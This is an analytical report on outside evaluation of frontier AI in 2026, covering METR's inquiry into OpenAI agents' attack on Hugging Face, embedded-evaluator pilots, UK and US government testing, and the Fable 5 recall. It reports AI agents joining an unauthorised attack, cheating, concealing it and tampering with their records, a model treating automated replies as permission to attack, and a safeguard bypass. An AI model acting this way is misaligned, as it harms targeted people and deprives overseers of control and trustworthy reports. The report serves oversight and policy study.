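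METR still said it did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol would enable fully automated AI research or that it met OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion was probably right, but it was a weak check on OpenAI's own judgment because METR's measurement had failed and some of the remaining evidence came from OpenAI.

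METR also found it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved so openly. OpenAI's monitoring had caught cheating and attempts to conceal it, so METR reasoned that it would probably catch worse behaviour, such as systematic power-seeking. That argument soon looked weaker, because OpenAI had overlooked the significance of its agents' unauthorised activity between May and July. METR itself warned that a future model with fewer visible faults might just have learned to avoid detection, and that outside testing of a finished model could not rule this out.

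OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post. METR understood informally that the teams were checking only for confidential information, and it did not change its conclusions or tone in response to their review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR told readers not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

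### Six days inside OpenAI

METR got much closer to OpenAI's internal evidence two months later. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined how OpenAI's agents had behaved during the attack on Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt joined as a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. The three spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

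OpenAI first gave the evaluators about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they noted gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a much larger set. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. To check whether much was missing, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the main message board.

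That check made them less dependent on OpenAI's choice of evidence, but they could not read all the transcripts. Many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. If the average was 3 million, the set contained 3.9 billion tokens, and a person reading 20,000 an hour would need almost a century of full-time work. So the investigators left most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack. The investigators caught several errors in the agents' work, expected they had missed others, and could not rule out that the model had lied to them.

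OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions, mainly about what the agents did, how they cooperated and how they reasoned. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes. The Decoder reported that METR had wanted a full investigation to cover much more, including which training runs had caused the misbehaviour and whether the fixes would work, and accepted that this could take weeks or months.

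The exclusions mattered because, within a week of the report's publication on 26 August, OpenAI had restarted its largest training run and declared Astra's safeguards sufficient. Both decisions depended on whether the new protections would prevent further attacks. Wijk and colleagues had no mandate to judge that, although they had explained a good deal about why the agents attacked, and their work informed OpenAI's own report.

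### The September pledges

In September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. Both men said these evaluators would have access to internal systems much like an employee's.

This went well beyond earlier practice. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had described outside assessments as a way to confirm safety claims or add to the evidence for them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release is too late, because some of the worst risks arise while a company is still training the model or using it internally. Danger also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a tester can't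 see from outside. The Hugging Face attack supports the argument made by Apollo, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a pre-release test would not have covered it.

Anthropic was the first to put its pledge into practice. In mid-October it gave six METR employees office space, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the withheld information. Anthropic also encourages staff to share information with METR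 as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

METR is the only evaluator with terms this good. Anthropic is creating three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish, while those in the middle get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August Risk Report. Anthropic can therefore stop SecureBio from publishing its findings in the area where Anthropic's threshold determinations are hardest for outsiders to check.

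Anthropic may have needed persuading. Reuters reported, in a story carried by NDTV, that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared trade secrets would leak. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open.

### What OpenAI put in place

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with four assessors.

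| Assessor | What it examines | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
| Apollo Research (six people, four months) | Whether models try to subvert controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Substantive talks only with pre-approved staff unless OpenAI is involved |
| Transluce (six weeks) | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Can't publish results on internal-only models |
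| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the terms fall well short of Altman's promise. None of the four has the task of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. ITPro reports that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September. thezvi notes that it did not mention Altman's earlier and stronger pledge.

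Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments had no agreed standards yet, that it expected to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they could ask to speak to other employees.

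The assessors have some protection. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to publicly explain the limits of its work as essential. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. If an employee tells Apollo something important in conversation, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

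Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the group's access as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on any request for more access, though Transluce will publish its requests and any refusals. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, which is a serious gap. If it found a problem in a model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, the public would not see the result.

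Transluce will give its complete findings to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and can take disputes to it. Since the committee seems to rely mostly on management for information, an unedited outside report would help it more than almost anything Transluce could publish. Transluce starts work in December, so nobody knows yet how the committee will respond.

These arrangements depend on the developers' continued consent. The pilots at OpenAI are short, and Transluce's published terms include no penalty if OpenAI ends the work early or declines to renew it. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. A developer that disliked a report could choose another evaluator next time without blocking publication.

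### The dismissed researchers

Evaluators also rely on employees to tell them where to look. According to thezvi, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn, all of whom had worked closely on the METR investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He says the stated reason was inappropriate sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration, and he takes no view on whether that was justified.

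After the November announcement, all three criticised the terms, saying they made it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wanted to. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said he had watched outside auditors bargain with OpenAI over small improvements in access during the week he left. He said he had asked colleagues why they were having these conversations at all, given Altman's promise, and nobody had a good answer.

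OpenAI is entitled to protect its trade secrets, and the dismissals may have been fair. They could still discourage other employees from talking openly to evaluators, because someone who isn't sure what they may share will probably say less. OpenAI could reduce this risk by giving staff a written list of what they may share and promising not to punish anyone who keeps to it. Private interviews would also help, and METR has asked developers to allow them.

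### What a full audit would cover

*Frontier AI Auditing* describes a more systematic approach than these pilots. An auditor would verify a developer's claims about four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks
- unintended behaviour by the AI system
- theft of models or data, or tampering with them
- harm from people's interaction with AI, such as emotional dependence

The auditor would examine the whole company, including its models, how it allocates computing hardware, and how it makes safety decisions. An accurate finding about one model can still mislead, because the company might control its main product well while running a riskier model internally, or change a filter the week after a test. The proposal grades the results by how much confidence they justify.

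| Assurance level | Duration | Access and purpose | Feasible when? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model; limited internal information | Now |
| 2: Moderate | Months at least | Some model internals, safety documents, decision records and staff interviews | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3: High | Several years | Full access to all models; authority to examine any concern | Not yet |
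| 4: Very high | Continuous | Full understanding of the company, to detect active deception | Not yet |

Level 1 is the recommended minimum for frontier AI, and level 2 is the near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Audits at these two levels can catch mistakes but are less likely to catch a developer that deliberately deceives the auditors. METR's position at Anthropic looks closest to level 2, while Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI look more like level 1. Only audits at levels 3 and 4 would give much protection against a company determined to hide a threshold crossing, and nobody can yet carry them out.

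To keep auditors independent, *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for them to disclose financial ties, and for standard contract terms so that a company can't shop around for a friendly reviewer. People moving in either direction between a developer and an auditor would have to observe a cooling-off period. A separate body would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. The government would approve that body's standards, but private auditors would do most of the auditing, since governments struggle to recruit enough specialists and keep up with the technology.

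Several contributors to this proposal work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could all gain work if developers adopted it. That is a reason to be cautious about its optimism over private auditors, but not to dismiss its case for deeper access. The proposal forecast that level 2 would be feasible by mid-2026. By late November, METR's arrangement at Anthropic was the only one of these pilots that came close to that level.

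### Staff and money

The evaluation teams are tiny compared with the companies they examine. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expected METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. METR can narrow its focus to the evidence behind a few important decisions, but it has to guess correctly which decisions those will be.

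The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites a documentary's estimate that more than 20,000 people work on artificial general intelligence and fewer than 200 specifically on AI safety. The second figure looks low if it includes the developers' own safety staff, but far more people do work on building AGI than on safety.

The work is also expensive. The computing for the Hugging Face investigation cost about $400,000 for six days, or roughly $67,000 a day. At that rate, fifty days a year would cost more than $3 million, excluding salaries. A nonprofit that refuses payment can probably afford this only if the developer supplies the computing for free.

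Much larger sums are available to firms with commercial ties. Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay directly for the work, which Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is leading. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, though this covers more than evaluation. They already ran a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, so Accenture does not meet a standard that a group of evaluators had argued for in an open letter. According to Tom's Guide, the letter said embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

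Goodfire's position at OpenAI is awkward for a different reason. OpenAI reportedly considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined. thezvi leaves readers to judge Goodfire's motives, but thinks its assignment looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI.

### Would a dependent evaluator soften its findings?

Financial auditing gives good reason to be suspicious of outside evaluators' independence. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites Enron and Wirecard as examples of what happens when auditors earn most of their income from a few large clients. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over much of what assessors investigate, or let it set different terms for each of them.

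METR and Transluce address the concern about money by refusing payment, but an unpaid evaluator still needs the developer to invite it back. Wijk and colleagues admit that their worry about discouraging companies from calling in outsiders after future incidents affected judgment calls during drafting and redaction. They also changed their report's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, though they stand by their substantive conclusions.

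The report was still damaging to OpenAI. It described hundreds of agents joining an attack they recognised as outside their task, and others tampering with their own records. So the pressure did not make METR hide the main facts. The pressure may have affected how strongly METR stated those facts, or which questions it agreed to leave out in July, and an outsider would have trouble detecting either.

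The right to publish is a better protection than refusing payment because it limits what the developer can do with a finding it dislikes. METR's right to dispute redactions at Anthropic is a clear improvement on its position at OpenAI in June, since readers will at least learn that Anthropic removed something and whether METR thought that was justified. But the right to publish doesn't help with evidence the evaluator never saw, and a report that appears a month after a model's release is too late to affect the release.

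Under pooled funding, no developer would pay its own evaluator directly. If one developer provides $4 million of an evaluator's $10 million budget, a harsh report could cost the evaluator 40% of its income. If four developers each paid $2.5 million into a fund and an independent board hired the evaluator, an angry developer could withdraw at most a quarter of the money, or none if contributions were compulsory. *Frontier AI Auditing* treats finding alternatives to direct payment as urgent, but the pilots at OpenAI and Anthropic still rely on the evaluators' own funds, the developer's money or free computing.

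Such a fund would make Accenture's position much easier to defend. It would help METR less, because METR already refuses fees and depends on developers mainly for access. METR would benefit more from a fixed term that Anthropic or OpenAI could not cut short after a critical report, and from a guarantee that the people approving a model would see METR's findings before deciding.

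## The UK and US testing institutes: government testers without a veto

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test frontier models for their governments, often before release. Unlike METR, they are publicly funded and can use classified information about threats. But they need developers to hand over unreleased models, and neither can stop a release.

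### Legal basis, money and access

AISI's mandate comes from a policy paper, not an Act of Parliament. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) states that the institute would give early warning of dangers, but would not be a regulator, take responsibility for release decisions, or certify any system as safe. In February 2025, ministers renamed it and narrowed its work to security and crime, leaving out bias and free speech (DSIT, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*). It is now part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister.

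The institute had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024, according to AISI. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* calls it the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the latest British Budget added £500 million, to be split among testing frontier AI, building AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

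CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the US Department of Commerce. It signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. On 5 May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* puts CAISI's total at more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, or about two a month since the first agreements. NIST gave no budget or staff numbers, so it's hard to judge how thorough these evaluations were.

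Both institutes publish only some of what they learn. According to the trade body techUK (2024), AISI keeps its methods confidential so that nobody can game the tests, and omits trade secrets and sensitive security information from its published results. CAISI's agreements are mainly meant to inform the government and encourage developers to improve their products voluntarily.

### What a government tester adds

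The British government argued in 2023 that only governments can test for national security risks, because the work requires very sensitive knowledge. This argument is most convincing for weapons. To judge whether a model would help someone build one, a tester has to know which step currently stops most attackers, and publishing that information would be dangerous. CAISI can test in classified environments and draws on a taskforce of specialists from across the US government. AISI works with Britain's defence laboratory and its National Cyber Security Centre.

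A developer also can't punish a government tester by withholding a fee, but governments have their own reasons to keep developers happy. On the day Britain renamed AISI, it announced an agreement with Anthropic to help the economy grow. CAISI is the US government's main point of contact for the AI industry, and its agreements also help officials track international competition in AI. A government that wants a developer to invest in the country or beat foreign rivals may not welcome a damaging report from its own testers.

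In principle, the public can hold these testers to account through elected politicians, but this can be slow. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained that AISI took almost two months to respond to his parliamentary committee's request for a meeting, then offered a date when members were away.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network. A complete attack required 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. No earlier model had finished, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

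The network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalise the model for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against good defences.

AISI found that a later version of Mythos Preview finished one simulated network in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier version. If the two versions were equally able, the later one would get at least six of the nine successes by luck about 18% of the time. But it also finished a second simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier version had never managed, so it probably had improved. A threshold determination can therefore go out of date even if the model keeps the same name.

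### GPT-6 Astra

Before GPT-6 Astra's release on 3 September, AISI tested in a simulation whether the model would attack targets outside its assigned task. It ran the tests without the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-5.5 never completed an unrequested attack, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and Astra's rate was 29.2%. Astra still occasionally attacked after AISI rewrote the instructions to make the limits clearer.

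Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting that the reply was probably automated. The older models never asked. AISI warned that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation, but thought it might also attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

These results point in the opposite direction from OpenAI's own test, in which GPT-5.6 Sol often tried to attack surrounding systems and Astra never did. Both can be correct, because the tests put the models in different situations. But someone would conclude from OpenAI's test alone that the problem was solved, and from AISI's alone that it had become almost five times worse. This is probably the best example from 2026 of why a developer's own tests aren't enough for a safeguard determination.

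### The network that was meant to last

After testing Mythos Preview in April, AISI built a series of harder simulated networks. It spent five months on the hardest, called Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The National Cyber Security Centre helped review the network's defences. *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (Mathur) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved it in none of its runs. The median successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

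A mistake in the set-up gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The network also had no human defenders, and the models ran without their usual safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The results therefore don't prove that the models could break into a well-run company.

These results give some support to OpenAI's decision to rate Astra Critical and GPT-5.6 Sol only High, since Astra succeeded every time and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. But AISI wasn't ruling on OpenAI's threshold, and it published the results three months after OpenAI decided.

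### Did the results arrive in time?

| Model tested by AISI | Announcement or release | AISI's full public account | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Announced 7 April | April, after the announcement | Ministers warned businesses |
| GPT-6 Astra (unrequested attacks) | Released 3 September | 28 September | No known change to the release |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (Zero Energy) | Released mid-November | 1 December | Officials urged organisations to reassess their defences |

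In all three cases, the full public account came after the developer had announced or released the model. The developers may have seen the results earlier, but there appears to be no public record of when. A minister told the House of Lords in June that AISI had access to Mythos and Fable before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* covered the Astra finding at launch, so OpenAI probably had at least a preliminary result before then. It's unclear whether OpenAI had that result by 1 September, when it declared Astra's safeguards sufficient.

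OpenAI says that AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra and that the public version came with stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. That doesn't show that AISI's results led to the safeguards, because OpenAI had already placed similar limits on earlier models.

The clearest effects were on the British government's own advice. The week after Anthropic announced Mythos, the UK government told business leaders that frontier models' abilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months before. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that, after the Zero Energy tests, the National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat cyber-risk assessments from 2025 or earlier as out of date. Such advice helps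 people prepare for a dangerous model, but it doesn't affect whether a developer releases one.

AISI may have more influence in private. It looks for weaknesses in safeguards so that developers can fix them before many people use the model. Between two generations of models, the time its testers needed to find a general way around the safeguards rose from minutes to several hours, according to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The developers' own work must account for part of that improvement.

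CAISI's influence is harder to trace because little of its work is public. AISI's blog lists three joint evaluations by the two institutes. In two of them, the institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release in 2024, but published the results after both models were out. There is no public sign that either developer changed its plans. In the third, published in July 2026, they reported that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, was behind the leading closed American models in cyber ability. Kimi K3's weights are public, so testers don't need the developer's permission to examine it.

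### Does giving up a veto keep access open?

The usual argument for advisory testing is that developers volunteer their models because the tester can't use the results to stop them. OpenAI's behaviour gives this some support. AISI published its unflattering account of Astra in September, and OpenAI still let the institute test GPT-6.2 Astra before release that autumn.

But Anthropic withheld one important model, Claude Mythos 5.1, from AISI for a reason unrelated to a veto. It said that only certain US organisations could use the model, which launched on 1 September. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reported that this was the first time AISI had been left out of testing an Anthropic model before release. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reported that the White House had asked Anthropic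 and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until the US government had reviewed them.

By 12 October AISI was testing the latest generation again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Even if a testing institute promises never to block a release, a foreign government could still cut off its access.

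The value of access also depends on what developers do with the advice. Suppose developers submit 90% of their dangerous models to an advisory tester, which identifies every one it receives as dangerous and persuades developers to hold back a third of them. The tester then stops 30% of dangerous releases. An equally skilled tester with a veto would stop more if developers submitted over 30% of their dangerous models. If submission were voluntary, though, developers might not submit the models they expected to fail.

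A law could avoid this trade-off by making testing compulsory, with or without a veto. Britain has not done so. Narayan urged companies not to release systems whose risks they can't control, but he could not make them comply. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that his October plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers, according to IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Britain would also struggle to force an American company to hand over an unreleased model, although it could make testing a condition of selling to British customers.

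The stronger argument against giving AISI a veto now is that it may not be ready to use one. It badly misjudged how long Zero Energy would last and made a mistake in setting it up. AISI also disclosed in its *Incident Report* that agents it was testing in July 2026 took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. According to OpenAI, AISI had given the agents open internet access without clearly telling them how they could use it. AISI has since tightened its security, and it ran the Zero Energy tests offline. Money and practice can fix these problems, but a tester that can block a product worth billions also needs a clear standard for when to do so, and AISI's tests don't provide one.

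A veto over closed models might also delay the spread of dangerous capabilities by only a few months. AISI found in 2026 that two leading models with public weights had about the same cyber ability as closed models released four to seven months earlier. That delay could still give defenders time to fix their systems.

AISI could have more influence without a veto if it published its main conclusions before release. In the earlier illustration, a developer that bears a fifth of the harm holds back a model only if the probability of danger is above 33%, so it still releases the model if AISI's private advice raises its estimate from 5% to 25%. If a public warning made lawsuits more likely to succeed, and the developer therefore expected to bear half of the harm, it would hold back the model at any probability above about 17%, and the same advice would stop the release. The details of a cyber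 test could help attackers, but a short statement that AISI has serious unresolved concerns would help them very little.

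## The US government and Claude Fable 5: a federal order overrides a developer

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models three days after their release, overruling the company's judgment that the safeguards were good enough. The department's testing institute, CAISI, has no power to force a withdrawal. Commerce relied instead on export-control law, which normally governs what American companies may send abroad.

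### From launch to recall

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency that also defends government networks, decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can choose to give the government such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

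On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. The government's voluntary review didn't exist yet, but Anthropic had already worked with the US government and Britain's AISI to look for weaknesses in Fable 5's safeguards.

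At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer who sued over the order. Anthropic couldn't quickly check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone.

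On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved US organisations. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

### Were the safeguards good enough?

Nobody disputed that the underlying model was dangerous in the wrong hands. Anthropic said Mythos 5 was better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. The government was therefore deciding whether Fable 5's safeguards kept those abilities from the public.

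The main evidence came from Amazon. Its researchers had found a way around the safeguards, and chief executive Andy Jassy told officials about it, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had a financial reason not to exaggerate.

David Sacks, a White House adviser, said on social media that officials had asked Dario Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, Sacks said the government acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had fixed the flaw. He also claimed that the bypass could make a cyberweapon work.

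Anthropic said the danger was far smaller. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular piece of code and fix any flaws. The company said the government had provided only verbal evidence. It argued that if a narrow bypass like this justified a recall, no developer could release a new frontier model, because nobody knows how to make safeguards that resist every bypass.

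Anthropic later tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says several less capable models found the same flaws. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

These results are good evidence that the examples in the report gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about the technique itself, which might also work on harder tasks that only Fable 5 can do. Anthropic said the technique exposed no ability specific to Mythos. The government has published nothing to show otherwise, so Anthropic has the stronger case on the public evidence.

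But a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards doesn't explain why the government also withdrew Mythos 5, whose approved users already had most of those abilities. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a second concern, that an organisation had gained access to Mythos and that China might benefit. That would explain why the order included Mythos 5 and focused on foreigners. It was unclear which organisation was involved or how it gained access, and Sacks's public account was mainly about the bypass.

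Commerce's account of the evidence is also incomplete. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls. In July he told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reported. Asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he pointed to CAISI. Yet Anthropic says CAISI tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI may have reached that view only after 12 June, or officials may have thought even very strong safeguards weren't enough for this model. CAISI's findings aren't public, so it's impossible to tell.

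### An export rule becomes a recall

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence to export something. Commerce has often used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls Lutnick's letter the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

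The rule Lutnick cited covers assistance to the military intelligence services of certain countries, including Russia and China. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, his letter covered every foreign national and didn't identify any military-intelligence use. He also cited a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

It's doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export, because the weights stay on Anthropic's servers and the user sees only the answers. The Harvard essay notes that the export bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The government might reply that foreign companies can extract the technology indirectly by training a rival model on Fable 5's answers, a practice called distillation. The essay argues that this is unconvincing, because the rules let companies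 share finished software with foreign nationals in the US even though a skilled engineer can sometimes recover the original code from it.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government. If a model's answer contains information needed to build a controlled cyberweapon, that answer could count as controlled technology. But this is a stronger argument for blocking dangerous answers than for blocking all foreign use. Rozenshtein also points out that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many lawmakers didn't think existing law covered it.

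Export law was also a poor match for the problem. The order restricted only foreign nationals' access, but an American criminal can use a bypass as easily as a foreign one. It led to a full recall only because Anthropic couldn't separate American users from foreign ones. A developer that verified its customers' nationality could have kept offering Americans a model with the same flaw. The order also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the models, including any who might have helped with the fix.

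Anthropic had no clear way to appeal. It could apply for a licence, but the letter gave no reasons it could rebut or standard it had to meet. Legion LegalTech, a customer, sued in federal court on 23 June to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). It dropped the case once access returned, so the court never ruled whether the order was lawful.

Members of Congress had asked Lutnick on 18 June to explain his legal authority and how Commerce had evaluated the models, and to say whether he had consulted other agencies, according to the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). Kessler told the House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law didn't require one for the kind of letter Commerce had issued. By contrast, an ordinary licence application also goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments.

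### What changed before approval

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. But if each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, Anthropic might notice and ban the user first, and it says the few answers that get through lack the detail an attacker would need. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

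Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell officials quickly about serious bypasses, and provide staff and computing for joint research. It also promised to work towards a voluntary security standard for the industry.

Anthropic has begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of bypasses. The proposed scale would rate a bypass on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's technique would probably have scored low on the first criterion, if Anthropic's tests are right. A shared scale could have narrowed the disagreement in June, but the government and Anthropic would still have needed to agree on which score justifies a recall.

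Lutnick wrote in his letter of 26 June that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for the approved organisations. Four days later he said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. He didn't publicly explain what had been inadequate before or why the new safeguards were sufficient. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the fix removed very little danger, and the government mainly gained earlier access to future models. If Sacks's account is accurate, the order closed a serious hole that Anthropic had refused to fix.

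### GPT-5.6: a request that was hard to refuse

The administration also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI agreed and, on 26 June, announced a preview for government-approved partners, with wider access to follow within weeks. According to CNA, Sam Altman did not object to extensive safety testing but said he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

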